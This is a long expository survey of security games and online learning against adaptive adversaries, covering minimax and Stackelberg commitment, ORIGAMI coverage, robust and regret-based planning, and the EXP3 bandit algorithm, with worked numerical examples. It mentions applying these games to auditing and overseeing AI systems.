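# Worst-case guarantees for learning agents facing adaptive opponents: security games and their use in AI systems

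## Games, commitment, regret and kinds of adversary

A security game is a mathematical model in which a defender spreads limited resources over several targets and an attacker chooses which target to hit. American agencies have used such games to schedule airport checkpoints and air marshals. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, proposed using them to decide which training data to audit, in which domains to test a language model, and which model to trust with which task. The related theory of online learning concerns how well a player can do when they have to learn about the opponent during the game. Both fields study worst cases because an opponent who watches and reacts can make past data a poor guide to what happens next.

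In the smallest example, a guard can watch one of two doors each night, and a thief tries one. If the guard follows a fixed pattern, such as always watching the front door or alternating, a thief who has observed him for a while can get in through the unwatched door. If the guard tosses a coin each night to choose, observing his past choices doesn't help, and the thief gets in half the time whichever door he tries.

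A fair coin is the guard's best strategy only when the doors lead to goods of equal value. Suppose the goods behind the front door are worth 3 and those behind the back door are worth 1, and the guard watches the front with probability $p$ and the back otherwise. The thief then expects $3(1-p)$ at the front and $p$ at the back. These are equal at $p = 3/4$, where he expects 0.75 at either door. With any other $p$, he can expect more than 0.75 at one of the doors.

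### Zero-sum games and the minimax value

Here the guard loses what the thief gains, which makes the game zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the two players' payoffs need not sum to zero. The guard's "front with probability 3/4" is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution from which the player draws an action. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. The minimax value of a zero-sum game is the best expected payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

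John von Neumann proved in 1928, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts, that for two players with finitely many actions the guarantees of the two sides meet. Write $u(x,y)$ for the first player's expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies $x$ and $y$. Then

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y) \;=\; v .$$

On the left, the first player reveals a mixed strategy and the opponent responds; in the middle, the order is reversed. The equality means that a player who uses an optimal mixed strategy loses nothing if the opponent knows it. For the guard, $v$ is −0.75. The thief can keep the guard from doing better on average by trying the front door one night in four, because the guard then loses 0.75 on average whichever door he watches.

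Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define it as the amount that a best-responding opponent wins beyond the game's value. The guard with the fair coin gives the thief 1.5 at the front door, so his exploitability is 0.75. A guard who never leaves the front door gives the thief only 1, at the back, for an exploitability of 0.25. So the predictable guard is harder to exploit than the random one. Randomising helps only at roughly the right odds. (Some papers average the figure over both players' strategies, so numbers from different papers do not always compare directly.)

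### Commitment and the security game

Outside zero-sum games, moving first in public can be an advantage. In Stackelberg commitment one player, the leader, fixes a mixed strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. The follower sees the odds and not the draw. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give a two-by-two example, in which the leader picks the row and each cell lists the leader's payoff first:

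| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the row player does better with a than with b in either column, so a sensible opponent expects a and answers c, and the row player gets 1. Suppose the row player instead leads by committing to play a and b with equal probability. The opponent, now the follower, values c and d equally. By the usual convention, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour and picks d, which gives the leader 2.5. The convention makes little difference here, because a leader who plays b 51% of the time makes d strictly better for the follower and still gets 2.49.

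A security game applies this to targets. Each target $i$ has four payoffs: the defender's when the attacked target is covered, $U_d^c(i)$, or uncovered, $U_d^u(i)$, and the attacker's in the same two cases, $U_a^c(i)$ and $U_a^u(i)$. Cover always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The coverage probability $c_i$ is the chance that the defender's mixed strategy protects target $i$, and an attack there gives the defender, in expectation,

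$$c_i\,U_d^c(i) + (1-c_i)\,U_d^u(i),$$

with the same expression for the attacker in his own payoffs. The defender cannot always choose the $c_i$ freely. An air marshal flies a tour and has to come home, so covering one flight settles which others he can cover. A defender who splits her time evenly between one tour over targets 1 and 2 and another over targets 2 and 3 ends up with coverage of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, whether or not target 2 deserves it.

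Real security problems are rarely zero-sum, because an attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, which hardly matter to the defender. Minimising the attacker's best payoff and maximising the defender's worst-case payoff, which coincide in the guard's game, can then require different strategies. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which a defender has one resource to cover three targets that the attacker values equally but she does not. To minimise the attacker's best payoff, she covers each target with probability 1/3. To maximise her own worst-case payoff, she should cover them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Anyone who calls a defence "minimax" in a general-sum game therefore needs to specify whose payoff it bounds.

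The Stackelberg model also requires the defender to know the attacker's payoffs so that she can predict his response, while he needs to observe only the probabilities in her strategy. One way to represent her uncertainty about his payoffs is to include several possible attacker types, each with its own preferences and best responses. For example, a burglar after cash and a vandal after windows will respond differently to the same patrol. Attackers may also observe nothing of the defender's strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that surveillance is costly and that some protection, such as undercover officers, is hard to see.

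### Repeated play and regret

Suppose now that the guard does not know what lies behind the doors or what the thief wants, and has to find out night by night. In the standard model of repeated play, which Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, set out, the learner has $N$ actions. In each round $t$ the learner picks a distribution $p^t$ over them, after which the adversary assigns every action a loss between 0 and 1. After $T$ rounds the external regret is

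$$R_T \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^t\,\ell_i^t \;-\; \min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_i^t ,$$

the learner's shortfall against the best fixed action, with the opponent's actual moves held unchanged. A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average external regret, $R_T/T$, goes to zero as rounds accumulate.

The benchmark never switches action. Blum and Mansour show that with a stronger benchmark, one that could switch every round, an adversary could force a regret of at least $T(1-1/N)$ on any learner. For two doors, that is half of all nights.

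A learner that does not randomise cannot meet even the modest benchmark against an adversary. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that the obvious rule, taking whichever action has done best so far, is optimal when payoffs are independent draws from one fixed distribution but fails completely against an adversary. The argument covers all deterministic rules. The adversary works out the learner's next action and gives it a loss of 1 and every other action a loss of 0. After $T$ rounds with $N$ actions, the learner has a total loss of $T$, while some action that the learner chose at most $T/N$ times has a total loss of at most $T/N$.

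Randomised rules avoid this problem. Randomized Weighted Majority, for example, gives all actions equal weight at first, reduces an action's weight by a small factor each time it incurs a loss, and chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights. If the factor is tuned to the number of rounds $T$, the algorithm's regret with $N$ actions is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. With two actions, this bound is about 0.17 per round over 100 rounds and 0.017 over 10,000. The guarantee is about long-run performance, so it offers little to a defender who can tolerate only a few breaches.

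In a repeated zero-sum game, a learner with low regret also has an average loss at most slightly above the minimax value. The frequencies of the opponent's moves over all $T$ rounds form a mixed strategy, and by von Neumann's theorem some fixed action loses no more than the game's value against it. The learner's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed action by at most $R_T/T$, so it exceeds the game's value by at most the same amount. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* gives bounds of this kind that hold for any opponent, and derives a new proof of the minimax theorem from them.

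### What the learner sees, and who controls it

The weighting rule needs full-information feedback, which means the learner finds out how every action would have done. With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the result of the action it took. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and the technical literature calls actions "arms" after their levers. Suppose a guard watches one door each night. If he learns each morning which door the thief used, he has full information. If he learns only whether he caught someone, he has bandit feedback. With two doors and a thief every night, he can still work out which door the thief used, but with three or more, he can't tell when he misses the thief.

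*Commitment Without Regrets*, by Balcan, Blum and colleagues, studies a repeated security game in which the defender faces a sequence of attackers of different types. A defender with full information learns which type attacked and can compute how that type would have responded to any other patrol, while one with partial information sees only which target was attacked. The paper measures regret against the best fixed mixed strategy for the same sequence of attackers, allowing each attacker to respond to that strategy. This differs slightly from plain external regret, which would keep the attacked targets fixed.

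Feedback can also be wrong, and it matters a great deal why. A camera that fogs up one night in ten produces noise: random errors that average out over enough nights. A thief who leaves muddy footprints at the door he did not use produces corruption, and he will choose the nights on which it does most damage. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, model both together. Each action's reward is first drawn from a fixed distribution, giving $r_S^t(a)$, and an adversary may then change it to $r^t(a)$, within a total budget $C$:

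$$\sum_{t}\max_a \left|r^t(a)-r_S^t(a)\right| \;\le\; C .$$

One example is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly triggers an advertisement without clicking on it, so that the advertisement looks worthless and a competitor's benefits. Standard algorithms for random rewards try every action for a while and then permanently drop those that perform poorly, so an adversary can get the best action dropped by corrupting only the opening rounds. Algorithms built for fully adversarial rewards avoid this problem but do worse when the rewards are not corrupted. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) notes that regret under purely random rewards can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, while adversarial guarantees are often far weaker, typically of the order of the square root. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret would be roughly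 14 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

Adversaries also differ in what they react to. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the loss in round $t$ as a function $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ of all the learner's actions so far. With an oblivious adversary, the loss depends only on the current action $x_t$, though the adversary may still choose the losses arbitrarily. An adaptive adversary may use the whole history, while a memory-bounded adversary uses only the current action and those from the last $m$ rounds. For example, a thief who plans the whole month in advance is oblivious, and one who checks only where the guard stood last night is memory-bounded with $m=1$.

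External regret has a weakness against an adaptive opponent. It compares the learner's result with that of the best fixed action against the same opponent moves, but the opponent chose those moves in response to what the learner did and might have moved differently against the fixed action. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to the fixed action. The minimax guarantee for repeated zero-sum games still holds against an adaptive opponent, since its proof uses only the moves the opponent actually made.

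### Three promises

"Robust" and "near-optimal" can refer to quite different guarantees, as the example of the unequal doors shows. Suppose the records indicate that the thief tries the front door on 80% of nights. The table compares the guard's average nightly loss if the records are right with the loss if the thief instead sees each night's odds and best-responds.

| Guard's method | Thief as in the records | Thief who best-responds |
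|---|---|---|
| Front door with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| No-regret learning, in the long run | about 0.20 | about 0.75 |
| Best response to the records (always the front) | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The 3/4 schedule has a guarantee that holds against every opponent move. It needs no data about the thief, but it gains nothing if the thief is careless. The no-regret learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best fixed action in hindsight, so after enough nights it can exploit a careless thief without the records. That benchmark can be poor, though, if every fixed action would have done badly. The guarantee is weaker in general-sum games, where Hartline describes results in which a strategic opponent manipulates such learners and earns more than it would have through commitment alone. The guard who trusts the records has a good average result against a modelled opponent, and does best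 of the three if the model is right but worst if it is wrong.

That last risk shows up in practice. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) compares strategies tuned to quantal opponents, who favour better actions but make mistakes, and finds that one family of these strategies is highly exploitable once the opponent stops making mistakes. Some compromises seem to reduce exploitability much more than they reduce the gain. One is to compute a response as if the opponent followed the model with probability $p$ and played freely otherwise. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, Li and Huang found that against one strongly flawed opponent, $p = 0.5$ captured 46% of the gain of a full best response with only 6% of its exploitability. The ratio varied a lot between opponents, so they also check the worst case of each finished strategy before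 playing it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem holds under the assumptions of its model. The guard's 0.75 is certain if there are two doors and he has their values right, but the guarantee does not cover a thief who comes through the window. Judging a guarantee therefore largely means checking its assumptions against the setting where it will be used.

Experiments need no such theorem, but they test only the opponents that the experimenters tried. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on Leduc poker by a standard reinforcement learning method and played it against a strategy close to equilibrium. The agent lost 0.72 per game, which suggests a mediocre player. Best responses to it won 2.39 per game on average over the two seats, slightly more than best responses to a random agent won against that agent. *Modular Discovery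 of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed baselines can also reward an agent that exploits the baselines' quirks and is itself easy to exploit.

In large games, nobody can compute the exact worst case. Full two-player no-limit poker, for example, has around $10^{160}$ decision points. Researchers instead search for a strong attack, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability. How far that bound falls below the true value depends on the attack. In a simplified but still large poker game, Timbers and colleagues' learned attacker found 99% of the possible gain against a random player and 69% against one that always calls. An older poker-specific search found 65% and 99% against the same players, respectively. An experimenter who used only one of these attackers would have rated one of the two players much safer than it was.

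Field deployments have real attackers, or at least the possibility of them, but they show that a system is feasible more easily than they show that it prevents attacks. If an airport police force runs a randomised schedule for a year, that is good evidence that the software can handle staffing limits and that officers will follow the schedule. It is much harder to tell whether the schedule stopped an attack, because serious attacks are rare with or without it and nobody can observe the same airport in the same year under the old schedule.

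## Theory: what a defender can guarantee when the game is known

Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets. An attacker gains 10 from target A or 4 from target B if the guard is elsewhere, and nothing if the guard is there. Whatever he gains, she loses. If the guard spends a share $c$ of his nights at A, the attacker expects $10(1-c)$ at A and $4c$ at B. As with the guard's two doors, the defender does best where the two are equal:

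$$10(1-c)=4c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c=\tfrac{5}{7}.$$

Her expected loss is then 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever target the attacker picks. If the guard always stood at A, the attacker would take 4 at B, and with an even split he would expect 5 at A. The 2.86 is an average over the guard's random draws. The loss on any single night is 0, 4 or 10, and an attack on A has a two in seven chance of succeeding.

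The guarantee depends on the values assigned to the targets, 10 for A and 4 for B. It fails if the defender underrates a target, but still holds if the defender overrates one and so wastes guard time. If B is really worth 6, the same schedule loses about 4.29, because the attacker goes to B, which is unguarded five nights in seven. A defender who knew the true value would have set $c = 5/8$ and lost 3.75. If B is really worth only 2, the attacker goes to A and the loss is the guaranteed 2.86, but a defender who knew the true value could have reduced it to 1.67.

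### Computing the best commitment

In the two-by-two game of the previous section, the leader chooses between a and b, and the follower between c and d. Committing to an even mix of a and b raised the leader's payoff from 1 to 2.5. Committing to b alone already gets her 2, because the follower sees the commitment and switches to d. When he plays d, she earns more from a than from b, so she plays a as often as she can without making him switch back to c, which is half the time.

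In 2006 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method for finding such commitments. The difficulty is that the follower's response jumps as the leader changes her odds, so her payoff jumps too. Their method fixes the response first. For each follower action $j$, the leader looks for the mixed strategy $x$ that serves her best among those to which $j$ is a best response:

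$$\max_x \sum_i x_i\,u_L(i,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\,u_F(i,j)\;\ge\;\sum_i x_i\,u_F(i,j')\ \text{ for every } j',$$

where $u_L$ and $u_F$ are the leader's and follower's payoffs. Everything here is linear in $x$, so each problem is a linear program, a kind that computers solve quickly even when it is large. The leader solves one per follower action and keeps the best result. In the two-by-two game, let $p$ be the probability of a. The follower is willing to play c only if $p \ge 1/2$, and the leader then earns $p$, at most 1. He is willing to play d only if $p \le 1/2$, and she then earns $2+p$, at most 2.5.

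Several attacker types make this much harder. The leader has to solve a separate linear program for each combination of the types' responses, and ten targets and five types already give 100,000 combinations. Korzhyk and colleagues note that Conitzer and Sandholm proved the problem NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that avoids this kind of rapid growth in computation in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If none does, a later result they cite rules out even good approximations in general.

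In practice, programmers put all the types into a single mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1, and a solver can discard many combinations without examining them. The software for Los Angeles airport used this kind of algorithm. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to attackers of several types who hit a varying number of targets. The hardness of finding the best strategy matters less for guarantees, because a defender can easily work out how each type would respond to any given strategy and what she would get. If she stops the solver early, she may miss a better strategy, but she still knows what hers is worth if her model is right.

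### Many targets

Even with one attacker type, a security game can be too large to write out in full. There are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ ways to place 10 guards on 100 targets. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) avoids listing them by working with the probability that each target is covered. Each target has only four payoffs, so 100 coverage probabilities and 400 payoffs describe everything that matters. If any guard can stand at any target, every set of coverage probabilities that adds up to no more than the number of guards can be achieved by a randomised roster.

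They also give a procedure, called ORIGAMI, that finds the best coverage without a solver. It generalises the equation for the two targets. To hold the attacker's expected payoff at target $t$ down to a level $x$, the defender needs coverage

$$c_t=\frac{U_a^u(t)-x}{U_a^u(t)-U_a^c(t)} .$$

The procedure starts with the target that attracts the attacker most and lowers $x$ step by step until the guards run out. Each time $x$ reaches another target's uncovered payoff, that target joins the group that needs cover.

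Suppose a defender has one guard for four targets, which are worth 10, 8, 4 and 2 to the attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded. Coverage of 0.2 on the first target lowers its expected value to the attacker to 8, equal to the second. Lowering both to 4 would take coverage of 0.6 and 0.5, which is more than one guard can supply. The defender therefore covers only these two targets, splitting the remaining 0.8 so that they stay equally attractive. The table shows the resulting coverage with one guard and with two.

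| Guards | Coverage of targets worth 10, 8, 4, 2 | Attacker's best expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56, 0.44, 0, 0 | 4.44 |
| 2 | 0.79, 0.74, 0.47, 0 | 2.11 |

Patrolling the unguarded targets even occasionally would be a mistake. With one guard, an attacker gets 4 at the third target, less than the 4.44 he expects at either of the first two. He therefore has no reason to attack the third, and guard time spent on it would make the first two less safe.

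The procedure can also stop because some target reaches full coverage. If the attacker gets a payoff of 3 from the publicity of a failed attack on a famous building, adding guards cannot reduce his best payoff below 3.

ORIGAMI chooses the defender's coverage using only the attacker's payoffs. If she added cover to the target she expects him to attack, another target in the equalised group would lose cover, because all her guards are in use, and he would attack that one instead. Her own payoffs matter only when he chooses among equally attractive targets.

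Tours and shifts make the problem somewhat more complicated. For air marshals, Kiekintveld and colleagues use a larger program that sets coverage for each tour. If the tours link flights in loops of odd length, the program can return coverage figures that no roster can achieve, although simple heuristics came close on realistic data.

### When the attacker may not be watching

All this assumes that the attacker knows the defender's odds of protecting each target. If the attacker does not, the natural benchmark is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. A defender who is unsure how closely the attacker is watching would seem to need two plans.

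A defender often does not need to know whether the attacker can observe her strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if every subset of the targets covered by a permitted patrol is also a permitted patrol, then any optimal Stackelberg commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. They also show that any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker, so she cannot choose the wrong one. The subset condition holds at Los Angeles airport, where each unit covers one place at a time. It fails for air marshals, who have to fly every leg of their tours. In principle a marshal could fly one leg as a civilian, but he would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the hijackers would have to believe that he wouldn't.

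The paper includes a game in which the condition fails. One patrol covers targets 1 and 2 together, and another covers targets 3 and 4, which never attract the attacker. The payoffs at targets 1 and 2 are as follows.

| | Target 1, covered / uncovered | Target 2, covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 |
| Attacker | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 |

The defender would much rather see an attack on target 1. If she always runs the first patrol, the attacker prefers target 2 and she gets −2. If she runs it half the time and he knows this, he expects 3.5 at either target. If she runs it slightly less often than that, he strictly prefers target 1 and she gets about 9.5. She benefits from sending a patrol where nobody will attack, but only if he knows her schedule. If he isn't watching, he expects the first patrol every time and attacks target 2, so she gets −2.5 from the mixed schedule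 instead of −2.

The two plans can differ a lot. In this game, wrongly choosing one does the defender little harm, but wrongly choosing the other does a great deal. Korzhyk and colleagues found that in randomly generated games without the condition, the Stackelberg strategy was almost always still a Nash strategy. Exceptions were much more common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

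In their equilibrium results, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. The attacker gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but the defender's can vary, so equilibrium play alone does not guarantee her a particular payoff. In another of their examples, she always covers the same target and he is indifferent between attacking there and elsewhere. She gets 1 in one equilibrium and 2/3 in another, depending on how he chooses between them.

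### Ties

The equalising procedure makes the attacker indifferent between targets by design, so its results depend on the convention that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. In the two-by-two game, the defender could avoid relying on that convention by shifting the odds slightly, but *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) shows that such a shift does not always exist.

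In one example, a single guard protects four targets. When the guard can go anywhere, the optimal coverage is 4/15, 1/5, 4/15 and 4/15, which leaves the attacker indifferent among all four. The defender wants him to attack the second target, so she shifts a little coverage from it to the others, and he then strictly prefers it. If the guard must instead follow one of four fixed patrols, the usual solution runs three of them a third of the time each and gives the defender a payoff of −1/3, assuming the attacker again picks the second target. But every small change to this mix makes one of the other three targets more attractive to him than the second, and the best payoff she can secure near the mix is about −2/3. A different mix, with the first and fourth patrols each used about half the time, secures about −1/2. The usual calculation therefore overstates her payoff and leads her to choose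 the wrong patrols. If the guard could skip individual stops, she could reduce coverage at the second target alone, which would solve the problem.

Guo and colleagues propose that the defender rely on an attack at a target only if some feasible strategy $x'$ makes that target the attacker's unique best response. She can then break a tie in that target's favor by mixing a very small share of $x'$ into her chosen strategy $x$, which gives $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha x'$. Targets that the attacker can never tell apart count as a group, and the defender assumes the worst one in it. Guo and colleagues prove that the usual solution can guarantee an arbitrarily worse payoff than theirs, and that finding theirs takes only moderately more computation. They worry particularly about agencies that use the optimistic figures to decide how many guards to hire.

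Current work still uses the convention. Chen and colleagues adopt it and also assume that both sides know each other's payoffs. Their defender can spread cover freely over targets, so the convention is probably less risky there than with fixed patrols.

### Payoffs that the defender has to estimate

A tiny margin offers little protection if the payoffs are estimates. In the two-by-two game, suppose the follower values the outcome (a, c) at 1.02 instead of 1. Against an even mix he now picks c, and the leader gets 0.5 instead of 2.5. A leader who played a 49% of the time would have been safe. Balcan and colleagues call the need to know the attacker's payoffs arguably the most severe limitation of the basic model. Defenders' estimates come from risk analysts and historical data and are typically highly uncertain.

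One response is to replace each estimated payoff with an interval. The 2016 survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* describes this as a key approach. For any given coverage, the defender then knows only a range for the attacker's expected payoff at each target. Suppose the ranges are 3 to 5 at A, 4 to 6 at B and 1 to 2 at C. The attacker can expect at least 4 at B, so he won't attack C, but he might attack A or B. A maximin defender assumes he will choose whichever of those two hurts her more. She evaluates every coverage this way and picks the one with the best worst-case outcome for her.

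The defender can choose a less pessimistic goal and minimise her largest possible regret, which is the gap between her result and what she could have had if she had known the true payoffs. This differs from a learner's external regret over many rounds because there is only one game, and the comparison is across possible payoffs. The survey defines a version of this criterion for wildlife patrols, in which the defender also has a statistical model of how poachers choose.

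The original two-target game shows how these criteria differ. Suppose each target is worth the same to the defender and the attacker. The defender knows that A is worth 10, but knows only that B is worth between 2 and 6.

| Schedule | Share of nights at A | Loss if B is worth 2 | Loss if 4 | Loss if 6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess (B worth 4) | 0.714 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 4.29 | 1.19 |
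| Maximin | 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2.08 |
| Minimax regret | 0.755 | 2.45 | 3.02 | 4.53 | 0.78 |
| True value known | varies | 1.67 | 2.86 | 3.75 | 0 |

The maximin defender plans as if B were worth 6 and loses 3.75 even when it is worth 2, because she has left A too exposed. The minimax-regret defender guards A more than she would if she planned for the best guess. Her loss is never far above that of the best schedule for the true value, but her worst loss is the highest of the three. Both schedules can be called "robust", even though the first shifts the guard toward B and the second shifts it toward A.

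A defender can also plan for an attacker who makes mistakes of limited size. Suppose the leader in the two-by-two game assumes only that the follower picks an action within $\varepsilon$ of his best. When she plays a with probability $p$, he prefers d to c by $1-2p$. She can be sure he plays d as long as this exceeds $\varepsilon$, so she can secure just under $2.5-\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ that is just under 2.4, a small loss compared with $\varepsilon = 0$. The guarantee falls towards 2 as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1 and then drops to 1, because even a pure commitment to b can no longer rule out c, and she does better to play a, which guarantees her 1. Experiments have to establish how far real people stray from best responses.

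The same bound also protects against errors in the leader's estimates of the follower's payoffs, a point Korzhyk and colleagues make about such models in general. If every estimate is within $\delta$ of the true payoff, then the estimated payoff of the follower's true best action is within $2\delta$ of the highest estimated payoff. The leader can therefore treat errors in her estimates as mistakes of up to $2\delta$ by the follower.

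*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) extends these ideas to games with several moves, in which the leader may be unsure of the follower's payoffs or, if the follower looks only a few moves ahead, of how he judges the positions he can see. This uncertainty is a bigger problem when there are several defenders. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) point out in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* that, under earlier solutions, a small change in the attacker's payoffs can dramatically alter the equilibrium and what each defender gets. They prove that an approximate equilibrium that withstands small changes always exists when the defenders act separately, and that playing it can leave the defenders substantially better off.

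### Is worst-case planning wasteful?

The maximin row in the table fairly illustrates the charge, since the cautious defender loses more than twice what she had to if B is worth 2. Kim and colleagues, who want to use security games to oversee AI systems, concede that such games assume a very strong adversary and ask what could be guaranteed against weaker ones. They defend the assumption that the attacker observes the defender's strategy, calling it a conservative design principle, because a policy that works when the strategy partly leaks is likely to work in milder conditions too.

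That defence covers only the pessimistic assumption in a Stackelberg solution, that the attacker knows the odds. The solution also assumes, optimistically, that he wants what the defender thinks he wants and will act on it. In the game with two patrols, the defender's payoff of 9.5 depends on the attacker preferring target 1. If a different attacker goes for target 2 regardless, she gets −2.5, whereas always running the first patrol guarantees her at least −2 against any attacker.

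Whether to trust the model then depends on how often the modelled attacker turns up. Even if every unmodelled attacker chose target 2, the half-time patrol would average better than −2 as long as the modelled attacker turned up more than about 4% of the time. Here insisting on the guarantee does look wasteful, since it would give up nearly all of a large gain to avoid a small loss. But suppose the defender loses 300 instead of 3 when target 2 is attacked while unguarded. The modelled attacker's payoffs and the Stackelberg solution stay the same, but the break-even point rises to about 93%.

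It is hard to see how a defender could be 93% sure about an attacker who has not yet come. Records cover only past attackers, and for rare and very damaging attacks there may be hardly any records. So the reply that a different attacker may turn up seems strongest for terrorism and similar threats. It is weaker for fare-dodging or petty theft, where a wrong model does little harm each time and the defender can soon see its errors from new cases.

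Much of the waste also comes from not knowing the payoffs exactly, and a defender can sometimes learn more about them. If she learns that B is worth between 3 and 5, instead of between 2 and 6, the largest regret of the maximin schedule falls from 2.08 to 1.03. She might pay analysts for that information or try to infer it from the attacks.

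## Theory: learning to defend from limited and noisy feedback

A defender who does not know what her attackers want can try to learn it from their attacks. With full information, the weighting rule described earlier would be enough, but she often has only bandit feedback. The standard method is then EXP3 ("exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation"). Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues designed it in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) for a gambler playing slot machines whose payouts an adversary controls.

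### EXP3

They write the algorithm in terms of rewards. In terms of losses between 0 and 1, with $K$ actions, it runs like this:

1. Give every action $i$ a weight $w_i = 1$.
2. In each round, set the probability of each action to $p_i = (1-\gamma)\,w_i/\sum_j w_j + \gamma/K$, where $\gamma$ is a small share of purely random exploration.
3. Draw an action from these probabilities, take it and observe its loss $\ell$.
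4. Estimate the loss of the action taken as $\hat\ell_i = \ell/p_i$, and that of every other action as 0.
5. Multiply each weight by $\exp(-\gamma\hat\ell_i/K)$ and go back to step 2.

Dividing by the probability in step 4 makes up for the rounds in which the learner does not observe an action's loss. If an action has probability 0.2 and a loss of 0.6 in this round, it scores 0.6/0.2 = 3.0 if the learner takes it and 0 otherwise. Its average score is 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6, which is the true loss. But the score has a variance of 0.2 × 3.0² − 0.6² = 1.44, whereas a learner with full information would record exactly 0.6 every time. For an action with probability 0.02, the score would be 30 and the variance 17.64. The exploration term in step 2 limits the scores and their variance by keeping every probability at or above $\gamma/K$. It also ensures that the learner can still try actions that did badly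 early on.

Auer and colleagues prove that if the learner tunes $\gamma$ to the number of rounds $T$, the expected regret is at most $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$. With ten actions, this bound is 0.126 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.013 over a million. The full-information bound for the same cases is about a quarter as large. A defender has only one run, so a bound on the expected value may not reassure her much. A modified version of the algorithm has regret of nearly the same order with probability $1-\delta$, for any $\delta$ she picks.

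No algorithm can do much better than this. In the proof, one action gives a reward slightly more than half the time and the others exactly half the time. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the difference is about 0.008, which is too small to find reliably in that many rounds. The opponent in this proof is just a set of biased coins, but the result is consistent with the logarithmic regret that algorithms achieve under purely random rewards. The logarithmic results fix the odds first and then let the number of rounds grow, so any difference eventually becomes visible, whereas a defender with a fixed number of nights cannot count on having enough time to detect it.

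EXP3 also weakens the need to know the game. In a repeated zero-sum game, a player who knows only how many actions she has and the range of the payoffs can still approach the minimax value. The defender with targets worth 10 and 4 needed those values to hold her expected loss to 2.86. With EXP3 she would get there without them, though the bound promises to bring her within 0.1 of it only after about 96,000 nights, or 260 years. (The bound covers the worst case, and most attackers would presumably let her learn faster.)

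Klíma, Lisý and Kiekintveld, in *Combining online learning and equilibrium computation in security games*, use EXP3 in a model of border patrol in which the defender sees only the people she catches. She still always observes her payoff, which is the number of catches. Her regret would be the same if she instead counted the people who got through as losses, because external regret holds the crossers' choices fixed, so each extra catch means one fewer miss. Slow learning is a bigger concern. Klíma and colleagues point out that such learners can do very badly at the start and cannot easily use expert knowledge, and they propose hybrids that start from the equilibrium of a rough model and then learn from the catches.

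### Learning which odds to commit to

EXP3 chooses from a small, finite set of actions. In a Stackelberg security game, the attacker responds to the probabilities with which the defender chooses her actions, so each round she has to pick one of infinitely many mixed strategies. She can't simply try out a grid of them, because a small change in the probabilities can make her losses jump.

Suppose one guard covers target A with probability $c$ and target B otherwise, and the defender loses 1 when an attacker hits an unguarded target. One type of attacker values A at 10 and B at 4, and switches from A to B when $c$ passes 5/7. Another type values A at 4 and B at 10, and switches at 2/7. If 80% of the attackers are the first type, the defender loses 0.37 per round on average with $c$ just below 5/7, and 0.71 with $c$ just above it.

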